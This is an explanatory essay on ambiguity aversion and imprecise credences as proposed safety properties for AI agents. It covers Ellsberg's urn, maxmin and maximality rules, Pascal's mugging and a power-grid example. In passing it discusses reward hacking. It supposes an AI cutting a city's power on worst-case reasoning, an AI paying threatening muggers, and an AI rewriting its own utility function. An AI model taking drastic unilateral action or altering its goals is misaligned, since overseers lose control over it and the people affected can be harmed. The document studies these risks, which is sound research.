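# Ambiguity aversion and imprecise credences as safety properties for AI agents

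## What ambiguity aversion and imprecise credences are

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over comparable options with unknown ones. An imprecise credence is a belief expressed as a range of probabilities instead of a single number, for example that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 20 and 60 percent. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued about both for decades, mostly in the context of human decisions. More recently, some AI safety researchers have proposed building them into AI agents. They expect an agent that considers a range of plausible probabilities to behave more safely than one that optimizes for a single best guess.

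Both ideas rest on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between uncertainty whose chances can be calculated, as in roulette, and uncertainty with no calculable chances, as when a firm has an untried invention. Economists call the first risk and the second ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty. It was long unclear whether the difference affected behaviour. Leonard Savage, building on Frank Ramsey's work, had proved that anyone whose bets obey a few plausible axioms acts as though she had assigned a probability to every event. For such a person, ambiguity reduces to risk, because her probabilities can be inferred from her bets.

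### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described a choice in which many sensible people deliberately break those axioms. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in a proportion the chooser does not know. Someone will draw one ball at random. The chooser picks between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

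| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often choose bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III, each time taking the bet whose odds they know. Bet I wins on exactly 30 balls, while bet II could win on 0 to 60. Bet IV wins on exactly 60 balls, while bet III could win on 30 to 90.

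No single assignment of probabilities produces that pair of choices. There are only two prizes, so an agent that maximizes expected value prefers the bet with the higher chance of $100. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r and contradicts the first requirement.

The axiom at stake is Savage's "sure-thing principle", under which a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and III and IV both pay $100 on yellow; otherwise the two pairs are identical. Ellsberg reports that many people, including Savage, kept to their choices after he explained that they conflicted with the principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes, some later experiments found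 the pattern to be rarer than its fame implies, and the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein attributed it to people habitually suspecting that bets are rigged by whoever offers them. For someone designing an agent, how often people show the pattern matters less than the fact that an agent with one probability distribution cannot strictly prefer both I to II and IV to III.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

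One alternative to a single probability distribution is a credal set, the set of all distributions that the agent treats as plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as a committee whose members each have a complete and precise opinion. For Ellsberg's urn, the committee has a member for every possible mix of black and yellow balls. Every member gives red a probability of one third, but their probabilities for black range from zero to two thirds.

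A credal set can also represent how much evidence supports a belief. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another has never been tossed. A precise reasoner may well give heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases. With credal sets, the tested coin gets 0.5 and the untested coin can get the whole interval from 0 to 1. Defenders of precise probabilities correctly reply that their reasoner still distinguishes the coins, because one more toss would change her opinion of the untested coin far more. But this difference gives her no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin now.

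When evidence arrives, the standard procedure is to update each probability function in the credal set separately by the ordinary rules of probability. This can be a problem for agents that are meant to learn. If the set starts with every probability from 0 to 1 for some hypothesis, the interval normally stays that wide however much evidence comes in, because for any updated probability, some prior in the set is extreme enough to produce it. A useful credal set therefore has to exclude some priors at the start, and someone has to choose which ones.

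The lower expectation of an option is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the credal set. In the urn example, the lower expectation is $33.33 for bet I and $66.67 for bet IV. It is zero for bet II, because there may be no black balls, and $33.33 for bet III, because there may be no yellow balls. An agent that follows the maxmin rule chooses the option with the highest lower expectation, so it takes I over II and IV over III, as Ellsberg's respondents did.

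In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms if and only if she behaves as if she ranked options by their minimum expected utility over some set of distributions. The distinctive axiom is a taste for hedging, which means that a person who is indifferent between two options never thinks a random mixture of them is worse than either. In the urn example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of zero, but if a fair coin decides between them, the chance of winning is exactly one third, whatever the urn contains.

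Ellsberg found pure maxmin too severe because it makes no use of what the chooser knows about which distributions are more likely. He proposed a weighted average of the lower expectation and the expectation under the chooser's best guess. The more she trusts her best guess, the more weight it gets. Suppose her best guess is equal thirds, she gives it a weight of one quarter, and the prize is worth 6 units. The four bets then score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4. She still prefers the first bet to the second and the fourth to the third, but these preferences weaken as her confidence in the best guess grows.

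### Maxmin and maximality

Maximality is a more permissive rule for the same credal set. It permits an option unless some single alternative has higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with a machine that has two levers, or "arms". Each pull pays either 1 or nothing. The first arm pays with a probability somewhere in [0.3, 0.7], and the second with a probability somewhere in [0.4, 0.8]. An unknown mechanism sets both probabilities again before every pull, so past results don't help predict the next one.

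The lower expectations are 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, so a maxmin agent pulls the second arm and can count on an average of at least 0.4. Maximality permits both arms because neither is better under every distribution. If the true rates are 0.3 and 0.8, the second arm is better by 0.5; if they are 0.7 and 0.4, the first is better by 0.3. The maxmin agent may be giving up as much as 0.3 a pull, and it will keep pulling the second arm even after a long run in which the first did better. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive as bait. It would be a poor policy where the rates are stable, since the agent ought to learn from its results.

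An agent with a precise prior, a single probability distribution held before seeing the evidence, might do the same. If it spreads its belief evenly over the permitted rates, it expects 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so it pulls the second. If its prior puts all its weight on the corner of the permitted region where the rates are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls the first. Aryal and colleagues want to make the point that the intervals alone do not determine which prior the agent should have.

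Maximality depends on how the two arms' rates are related, as well as on their intervals. If the second arm's rate always exceeded the first's by exactly 0.1, the intervals would be the same as before, but every distribution would favour the second arm, so only the second would be permissible. Permissibility also differs from indifference. If the first arm in the original example had a bonus of 0.05, both arms would remain permissible, but an agent that had been indifferent between them would switch to the first.

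The maxmin rule can lead to a choice that no member of the committee would make. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent, and six options, of which maximality permits four. Of these four, the first pays 4 on heads, the second pays 4 on tails, the third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and the fourth pays 2.35 regardless. A maxmin agent takes the sure 2.35, because the third option's expected payoff could be as low as 2.28. But the sure 2.35 is not the best option at any probability of heads. Below 40 percent the tails bet beats it, between 40 percent and two thirds the third option does, and above two thirds the heads bet does.

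The two rules are compatible. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats unanimity across the set and comparison of minimum expectations as two standards of rationality that can rest on one set of distributions, though it reserves the word "objective" for unanimity. If every distribution in the set ranks one option above another, that option also has the higher minimum expectation, so a maxmin agent prefers it too. When the distributions rank the options differently, maxmin usually still yields one answer, Troffaes observes, even in complete ignorance, while the list of permissible options under maximality grows with the agent's uncertainty. An agent built on maximality therefore needs a default action for when its rule does not single out an option, and much of its safety may depend on that default.

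### Risk aversion and pessimism

Risk aversion concerns known probabilities. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AIs to prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. Such an AI can have precise beliefs. It prefers the $40 because it values each extra dollar less than the one before. On the utility function that Forethought uses as its running example, the sure $40 scores about 0.33 and the gamble about 0.32. Risk aversion of this kind cannot explain ambiguity-averse choices in Ellsberg's urn problem, because there are only two prizes and every agent that prefers more money wants the best chance of the larger one, whatever its attitude to risk. An agent can also be neutral about risk and still follow the maxmin rule.

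Ambiguity aversion also differs from pessimism. Suppose a pessimist is convinced that the urn holds only 10 black balls and 50 yellow. She prefers bet I to bet II, as most people do. But she also prefers bet III, which by her count wins on 80 balls, to bet IV, which wins on 60, whereas most people prefer bet IV. An ambiguity-averse chooser doesn't assume one particular mix of balls, and the worst case she considers depends on the bet. For bet II it is an urn without black balls, and for bet III it is an urn without yellow ones. Ellsberg called this attitude "conservatism, not pessimism".

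In AI safety, ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with the caution that a precise prior can produce. Evidence that the latter works does not by itself support using credal sets. For example, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent with a single prior that treats an enormous negative reward as possible, although the real environment never delivers one. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar schemes that might lead to the enormous loss. When its prospects look poor, it hands control to a mentor, a trusted human or policy.

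### The safety claim and the worries about it

In machine learning, an agent receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on everything that has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number called the reward after each action, and training pushes it towards policies that collect more reward over time.

Designers can seldom express what they want as a number, so they train agents on a proxy reward, a measurable score that only approximates their aims. For a chatbot, the proxy is often a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy without doing what the designers wanted. More optimization can make it worse, because a more thorough search is more likely to find cases where the score is wrong.

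Ambiguity enters here because many different reward functions may fit the same limited data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) discusses a remedy in which the system judges a policy by the worst reward function in a region around the best-fitting one, which is a lower expectation in all but name. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences.)

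The safety claim takes two forms. The first is worst-case caution. An agent that guards against the worst plausible model will avoid an action if it cannot rule out catastrophic consequences, even if its best guess is that the action is harmless. Aryal and colleagues find this attractive because a lower expectation guarantees a minimum level of performance whichever model in the set is true. Quantilizers and KL penalties also offer worst-case protection, by keeping an agent close to a familiar way of acting.

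The other form is resistance to fanaticism, where fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff or loss decide what to do. The stock example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises astronomical rewards in return for a wallet. Suppose the plausible probabilities that a $10 payment will bring the reward run from zero to one in a billion. An agent with a precise prior above zero pays if the promised reward is large enough. A maxmin agent keeps its money, because the lowest expected value of paying is a loss of $10. An agent that follows maximality may do either. The credal set doesn't settle the choice without a decision rule, so the philosopher André Neiva is right to work through five rules one at a time when writing on Pascal's wager with an imprecise credence in God.

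The protection is also one-sided, since the same maxmin agent pays the $10 if doing so would avert an astronomical loss. Its worst plausible model is now the one in which the danger is real. Critics worry that, on a larger scale, an agent that takes seriously some model in which inaction ends in catastrophe may conclude that drastic action is the cautious course.

The opposite objection is that the agent may be paralysed when nearly every option is permissible or has a terrible worst case. It may then fail to act or fall back on its default, which is not always safe. Ellsberg saw early on that his rule would favour familiar strategies over new ones, perhaps even when the familiar strategy was highly risky.

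A third worry is that an agent can be exploited or, less seriously, miss a good bargain. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. An agent that applies the maxmin rule to each bet separately refuses both, because each has a possible expected loss of 10, although together they would have paid 5 for certain. Looking ahead to the second bet solves this case, but agents do not always know what they will be offered next. The last worry is poorer performance. In a simulated world that was mostly safe, Aryal and colleagues found that their worst-case agent gave up much more reward than the Bayesian agents they compared it with.

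The evidence is of several kinds, each with its own limits. An argument from a case can establish that a rule has an unwelcome consequence, but not how often an agent would run into it. A mathematical proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, but the assumptions can be demanding. Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the agent's prior includes the true environment, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), on pessimism as a remedy for reward hacking, describes its own theoretical setting as a simplified abstraction. Economic models show what a clever trading partner could do to an ambiguity-averse agent, though not whether a deployed AI would meet one. Simulations measure performance. Proofs of coherence by themselves imply nothing about it, as Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*. In their repeated coin-betting task, the best precise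 reasoner did better than the imprecise ones they had tested, but betting on a coin is very different from acting in an open-ended environment. Experiments on neural networks can test whether trained systems detect their own ignorance and whether pessimism reduces reward hacking, usually on benchmarks where nothing catastrophic can happen. Observations of current language models show how those models choose when the odds are missing, but not why they choose that way or whether they would do the same when the stakes were real.

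## Arguments from cases: tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

The idea that imprecise credences protect against fanaticism comes from the philosophy of religion. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that reason cannot settle whether God exists, that everyone must still live as if one answer were true, and that belief is the better bet. A person who wagers for God stakes her finite worldly life on the chance of an infinitely happy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the argument as an expected-value calculation. If p is her probability that God exists, wagering for God is worth p times infinity plus some finite amount, which is infinite for any ordinary p above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected value, so wagering for God has the higher expected value however small p is.

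If the prize is infinite, however, wagering for God outright has no higher expected value than leaving the choice to chance. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads also has an infinite expected value, because half of infinity is infinity. As Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the same is true of someone who leaves the decision to a lottery with a million tickets. An enormous but finite prize avoids this problem, because halving the chance of winning it halves the expected value.

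Pascal's mugging is the finite version. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal tomorrow if he hands over his wallet today. Pascal at first resists by lowering his credence as the offers rise. He thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that he would get back ten times the contents of his wallet, but a much smaller chance that he would get back 2,000 times the contents. Then the mugger claims magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion and values his wallet at one happy day. By his own numbers, he would give up one happy day for an expected hundred, so he hands over the wallet.

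Bostrom's Pascal has an unbounded utility function, so there is no limit to how good an outcome can be for him. Anyone who maximizes expected value with such a function is committed to fanaticism. Hájek and Jackson define this as the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, that probability of getting some larger finite good is better than having the smaller good for sure.

### An agnostic whose range includes zero

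Hájek (2000), in *Objecting Vaguely to Pascal's Wager*, noticed that Pascal's argument already resembles a test of unanimity. Belief is supposed to be the right choice whatever probability a person assigns to God's existence, unless she is a strict atheist and assigns zero. A single person with a vague opinion can have the same spread of probabilities within her own credal set. If the set includes zero, the argument does not favor belief on every probability in it.

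Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, explains why rationality does not require this agnostic to believe in God if a secular life would be better than a religious one in a godless world. Belief has infinite expected value at every positive probability in her range, but the range also includes zero, where the secular life is better. Neither option is therefore best across the whole range.

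The same reasoning applies to a mugger who asks for 5 units and promises 10¹⁵ in return. Let p be the probability that he delivers. Refusing is worth 0, and paying has an expected value of p × 10¹⁵ − 5, which is positive if p is above 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If an agent's credence covers the range [0, 10⁻⁶], the expected value of paying runs from −5 at the bottom of the range to almost a billion at the top. A maxmin agent therefore refuses to pay, while maximality permits either choice.

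If the bottom of the range is raised to 10⁻¹², the lowest expected value of paying becomes 1,000 − 5 = 995. Paying is then better than refusing under every distribution in the set, so both rules require it. The agent is still very unsure of the probability, since its highest estimate is a million times its lowest, but this uncertainty doesn't help it avoid paying. Kowalczyk states in *Saving Fanaticism* that, in general, a fanatical argument survives imprecise probabilities if all of them are at least some fixed positive number, and fails if they come arbitrarily close to zero.

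A much smaller fixed lower bound still fails against a large enough promise. With a bound of 10⁻²⁰, the agent can turn down 10¹⁵, but it has to accept if the mugger raises his promise to 10²¹. To refuse promises of every size, the agent needs a lower bound of zero, or one that falls at least as fast as the promise grows. A precise agent can also refuse them all if its credence falls that fast. Bostrom's Pascal lowers his credence in the larger repayments in this way, and he would have kept his wallet if he had continued.

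The defence also depends on the decision rule. Duncan thinks that someone who can't specify the probabilities any further should fall back on a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and maxmin is only one candidate. Another is to minimize her maximum regret. That rule favours paying in the example, because paying could be worse than refusing by at most 5, while refusing could be worse than paying by almost a billion. A third is to take a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. Paying then wins if the highest value gets a weight of more than 5 in a billion. Ellsberg's compromise between the lowest expected value and a best guess gives no more protection. If the best guess at the probability is 10⁻⁹ and has a weight of one quarter, paying scores about 250,000.

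Neiva finds a similar division among rules for Pascal's original wager. When the range of credences in God's existence has a lower bound above zero, all five rules he considers require the wager. When the lower bound is zero, only "maximax", which picks the option with the highest possible expected value, clearly requires it. The verdicts of maxmin and the other three rules depend on whether a religious or a secular life is happier if there is no God, which Neiva thinks is a question for empirical research. The mugging is simpler in this respect, because someone who pays a lying mugger only loses money.

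### When the promise becomes a threat

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In the original version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it.

Suppose the mugger threatens to inflict a loss of 10¹⁵ unless he gets his 5 units. Paying costs 5 for certain, if he keeps his word. Refusing has an expected value of −p × 10¹⁵, where p is the probability that he carries out the threat. For the agent with the range [0, 10⁻⁶], the worst-case expected loss from refusing is a billion, at the top of the range, so a maxmin agent pays. A precise agent with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ expects to lose only 0.1 by refusing, so it refuses.

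| Agent | Pay 5 to gain 10¹⁵ | Pay 5 to avoid losing 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Precise credence of 10⁻¹⁶ | refuses | refuses |
| Precise credence of 10⁻¹² | pays | pays |
| Maxmin, range [0, 10⁻⁶] | refuses | pays |
| Maximality, range [0, 10⁻⁶] | may do either | may do either |
| Either rule, range [10⁻¹², 10⁻⁶] | pays | pays |

Only the maxmin agent with a range down to zero treats the promise and the threat differently. For any given p, the advantage of paying over refusing is p × 10¹⁵ − 5 in both cases, and precise agents and agents that follow maximality respond only to that advantage. A maxmin agent instead judges each option by its own worst case, so it tends to favour the option with the more certain result, which is refusing when the mugger makes a promise and paying when he makes a threat.

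A mugger who understands this will make threats. A lower bound of zero let the agent refuse promises, but its response to threats depends on the upper bound. Duncan derived the condition for a God who punishes unbelievers. Maxmin permits unbelief only if the upper bound is no higher than the disutility of false belief divided by the disutility of the punishment. If the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken religious life, the unbeliever's upper bound can be at most 1 in 1,000. In the mugging, it can be at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. An agent that wants to resist threats must therefore be very confident that they are empty, and a wide credal set represents a lack of such confidence. With the range [0, 10⁻⁶], the maxmin agent would pay a ransom of up to a billion, and ten times as much if the threat were ten times larger.

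Duncan borrows three conditions from John Rawls for when a maxmin rule is reasonable: the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the worst outcome of the chosen option is satisfactory, and the rejected options have intolerable worst outcomes. The promise does not meet the third condition, because the worst result of paying is the loss of 5 units. The threat arguably meets all three. By Rawls's standard, then, maxmin is more appropriate for the threat than for the promise, so it is hard to dismiss the agent's giving in to the threat as a misuse of the rule.

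One reply is that the mugger might do the opposite of what he says. Suppose the agent thinks he might inflict the loss even if it pays, and gives this the same probability range of [0, 10⁻⁶]. Then paying has a worst case of −10⁹ − 5, refusing has a worst case of −10⁹, and the maxmin agent refuses. Duncan thinks a version of this objection defeats Pascal's original wager. But the reply fails if the upper bound for a loss after refusal exceeds the bound for a loss after payment by more than 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, because the agent then pays. When a reader of Yudkowsky's post raised the objection, another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that even a very slight tendency to do so would be enough.

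Maximality does better if the agent refuses by default. With the range [0, 10⁻⁶], such an agent may turn down both the promise and the threat. But the protection comes from the default, since an agent with the same beliefs that paid by default would lose its 5 units both times.

### Should the range include zero?

An imprecise agent's protection against promises of enormous payoffs depends entirely on the lower bound of its credence, so that bound needs a justification. Hájek suggested that a range starting at zero could simply reflect what a person is prepared to say ("it could be as low as 0") or which bets she would accept. Duncan replies that this shows only that some people have such credences, not that they are rational to have them. He also objects that a person with this range would refuse to pay even a penny for a ticket worth $100 million if God exists.

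Duncan's main objection is that Hájek's agnostic is dogmatic. Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero, so the bottom of her range stays at zero whatever she observes. Duncan doesn't believe in God, but he can describe what would change his mind, such as a booming voice from above followed by a proof of Goldbach's conjecture written in the sky. The agnostic couldn't become a believer even if she saw the same things.

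Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, agrees with Hájek that the wager fails for an agnostic whose range includes zero, but argues that no rational person has such a range for a contingent claim, one that could be either true or false, so the wager survives the move to imprecise credences. According to Neiva, she requires a rational person to be more confident of any contingent claim than of a contradiction, which has probability zero. This requirement can hold only for the credences a person starts with because, as Neiva points out, learning something by ordinary updating reduces the probability of its negation to zero, and the negation may well be contingent. Hájek and Jackson note that the agnostic could also reply that God's existence is not contingent, since many philosophers of religion think God exists necessarily or not at all. That reply doesn't work against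 the mugger, whose powers are surely contingent.

Rinard's conclusion matters less for the mugging when the prize is finite. Suppose an agent's range contains every probability between 0 and 10⁻⁶, excluding zero. If the prize is infinite, the agent must accept the wager, because every probability in the range gives the wager infinite expected value. If the prize is 10¹⁵, refusing is better on the probabilities in the range that are below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so maxmin again requires refusal and maximality permits it. To defeat the defence, a critic has to show that a rational range has a positive lower bound, which is a stronger claim than that it excludes zero.

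A credence range from 0 to 1 prevents learning even if it excludes both endpoints. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) shows this with an urn whose marbles are either all green or exactly one tenth green. Even after four billion green draws in a row, the range for "all green" is as wide as before.

Suppose the agent in the example observes something a billion times more likely if the mugger is truthful than if he is lying. The top of its probability range rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 0.999, but the bottom stays at zero. The maxmin agent still refuses the promise, despite very strong evidence for it. Faced with the threat, it would now hand over nearly everything at stake. The evidence has therefore made it more vulnerable to threats but no more willing to accept genuine offers.

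A lower bound that shrinks as the promise grows has a different weakness, which is that modest evidence can reverse the agent's decision. If the bound is 1 divided by the prize, or 10⁻¹⁵ in the example, the lower expectation of paying is 1 − 5 = −4, and the agent refuses. But evidence that is only six times more likely if the mugger is honest raises that expectation to about +1, and the agent pays. Bostrom's mugger offers his pale face and dark eyes as evidence that he comes from the "Seventh Dimension", and an agent with this bound would pay if it gave those details that much weight.

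If the bound fell faster, for instance with the square of the prize, the agent would need evidence of more than 5 × 10¹⁵ to one before it would pay. As the prize grows, this requirement soon becomes impossible to meet. In Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). No agent could ever collect strong enough evidence to justify accepting that offer, even if it were real.

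### Bounded utility and ignoring small probabilities

Precise agents also have remedies for fanaticism, and two of them work against threats as well as promises. The simplest is to bound the utility function. If no outcome can be better than 10⁶ or worse than −10⁶, then even at a credence of 10⁻⁶ the mugger's promise has an expected value of at most 1 unit, and his threat carries an expected loss of at most 1 unit. Every agent in the table above would keep its 5 units in both cases.

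The utility bound has to be low relative to the agent's credences, which is harder to achieve for a maxmin agent. With limits of plus and minus 10⁸, a precise agent with a credence of 10⁻¹² easily refuses the threat. The maxmin agent whose credences range up to 10⁻⁶ calculates a worst-case expected utility of −100 and pays. A low bound also gives an agent near its upper limit little reason to pursue further benefits, even large, real and likely ones.

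The other remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson quote the philosopher Nicholas Smith's principle that, for any lottery an agent faces, there is some probability below which it need not consider outcomes. If that threshold is one in a billion, a precise agent with a credence of 10⁻¹² ignores both the promise and the threat. The maxmin agent still pays in response to the threat, because the top of its credence range, one in a million, is above the threshold.

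Critics doubt that any threshold can separate the silly cases from the serious ones. In an example that Hájek and Jackson take from the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek, a warlord asks for a wallet. In return, she will release a medicine that could save millions of people if it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance of snow is tiny, but giving her the wallet seems more reasonable than giving it to the mugger. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that an agent that discounts small probabilities can be led into a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

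Some philosophers think the mugging reveals less of a problem than it seems to. Kowalczyk imagines a rescue boat that can either go to an island with one person on it, where rescue is certain, or try for an island with four people, with a one in three chance of success. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is where. Then each of them has a 3 in 15 chance of survival if the boat goes to the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if it tries for the large one, so trying for the large island is better for everyone. It shouldn't matter who is on which island, so trying for the large island is also better when the captain knows who is where. The argument works for any probability of success above zero, provided that the large island has enough people on it.

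*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism requires accepting worse things, such as letting the ranking of present options depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues for an intermediate position, on the grounds that avoiding fanaticism in every case conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be made better or worse.

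Even if these arguments succeed, they don't rule out refusing a mugger. Kowalczyk supposes that a reliable expert puts the chance of a gamble saving 100 quadrillion lives at 1 in 80 quadrillion. If the expert's estimate could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, and it's unclear whether the gamble is better than saving one person for certain. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, similarly continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected-value calculations.

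### Applications to AI agents

Yudkowsky's post raised a worry about AI systems built on some practical version of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that gives a hypothesis more weight the shorter the computer program needed to express it. His mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. The program that computes such a number is very short, so making the threat bigger lowers the hypothesis's probability only slightly. Yudkowsky saw that an AI that simply followed its calculations would have no reason to dismiss the mugger as a human would.

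Using several priors of this kind would not solve the problem. Under each of them, the probability shrinks far more slowly than the stakes can grow, so a large enough promise has a positive lower expectation under any finite set of them. The designers would have to deliberately add a more sceptical prior to the credal set.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives another example, in which a stranger tells an AI devoted to making paperclips that he controls the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him some resources. A credence of 10⁻¹² is enough to make the AI comply. It might therefore want to change its own utility function so that such threats no longer work. This would be a questionable kind of safety, since the AI may end up with goals its designers did not choose.

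Nobody seems to have worked out Hájek's reply for an AI agent. The closest formal work is Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by a form of Solomonoff induction. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of its future, which leaves some probability unassigned. A common reading treats this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance, and they compute expected utilities with a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. They address how to value histories that break off, not how to answer a mugger. The two AI examples that do involve a mugger both use threats, and against a threat the maxmin rule makes an agent with a credence range of [0, 10⁻⁶] easier to rob than a precise agent that thinks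 the mugger is almost certainly lying.

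## Arguments from cases: when planning for the worst favours drastic action

The maxmin rule can lead an agent to drastic action even without a mugger. It reliably favours waiting only when waiting is safe under every model in the agent's set. If waiting is certain to be worth 0, a maxmin agent rejects any action that might turn out worse than 0. But if even one plausible model makes waiting disastrous, the agent must compare that disaster with the worst that acting could bring, and it may choose to act.

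### Waiting or intervening

Suppose an AI system runs a power grid and sees unusual readings. It can wait or cut power to a city. Under a benign model, the readings come from a faulty sensor, and a blackout would be a waste. Under a threatening model, a chain of failures is about to destroy equipment across the country, and a blackout would stop it. Under a backfiring model, which the system doesn't consider at first, the blackout itself causes a wider collapse.

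| Model | Payoff of waiting | Payoff of intervening | Regret from waiting | Regret from intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Threatening | −1,000 | −60 | 940 | 0 |
| Backfiring | 0 | −2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

An option's regret under a model is how much worse it does than the best option under that model. An agent that follows the minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

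With only the benign and threatening models in its set, a maxmin agent cuts the power, because its worst outcome is −60 if it does and −1,000 if it waits. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret also cuts the power, because its maximum regret is 50 if it does and 940 if it waits. An agent that gives the threat a probability of 1 percent waits, because it expects to lose 10 by waiting and 50.1 by cutting the power. It would cut the power only if it gave the threat a probability above about 5 percent. Maximality permits both options, since each is better under one of the models.

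A less extreme credal set can have the same effect. Suppose the set contains every probability of the threat from 0 to 10 percent, with the remaining probability on the benign model. At 10 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 100 and intervening an expected loss of 51, so a maxmin agent still cuts the power. It behaves like an agent with a precise credence of 10 percent in the threat. The minimax regret rule favours waiting here, because waiting has a maximum regret of 49, while intervening has a maximum regret of 50, from a needless blackout. It would favour intervening if the top of the range were slightly higher.

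Adding the backfiring model to the original two lowers the worst payoff of intervening to −2,000 and raises its largest regret to 2,000, so both rules favour waiting. A fourth model, in which waiting has a payoff of −3,000 and intervening a payoff of 0, would make both rules favour intervening again. Neither calculation uses the probabilities of these extra models, so the agent's choice depends on whether its designers or its learning process put them in the set.

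Economists have met the same problem in setting interest rates. William Brainard's classic 1967 analysis implied that a central bank unsure how its policy works should respond cautiously to news. In a later approach called robust control, economists look for policies that avoid large losses in every relevant scenario, however likely each one is. As Barlevy recounts in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, early applications seemed to contradict Brainard, because they implied that an uncertain central bank should react more aggressively to signs that it would miss its target. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found more aggressive policies in most but not all of the cases they examined. Giannoni (2006), in *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, likewise found that the robust policy probably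 involves a stronger response to inflation.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen showed that whether planning for the worst leads to more aggressive policy depends on the kind of uncertainty. In their model of the US economy, rules designed to guard against unspecified errors or one-time shifts in parameters were more aggressive than the ordinary optimal rule, while those designed to guard against mistakes about the economy's dynamics were less aggressive.

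### The dispute over precaution

The corresponding dispute in regulation is about the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that society should guard against serious harms before anyone has established how likely they are. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so a regulator who tried to take every precaution could neither act nor do nothing. In the grid example with all three models, there is a precautionary case both for cutting the power and for leaving it on.

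The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle. He imagines a choice between option A, which leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. B seems the wise choice for someone with no idea of the odds. Gardiner concludes that precaution is right when Rawls's conditions for using maxmin hold, including that the chooser cares little about the gains she gives up. He thinks climate change meets all of these conditions, partly because the costs of stabilizing emissions are manageable compared with the possible damage.

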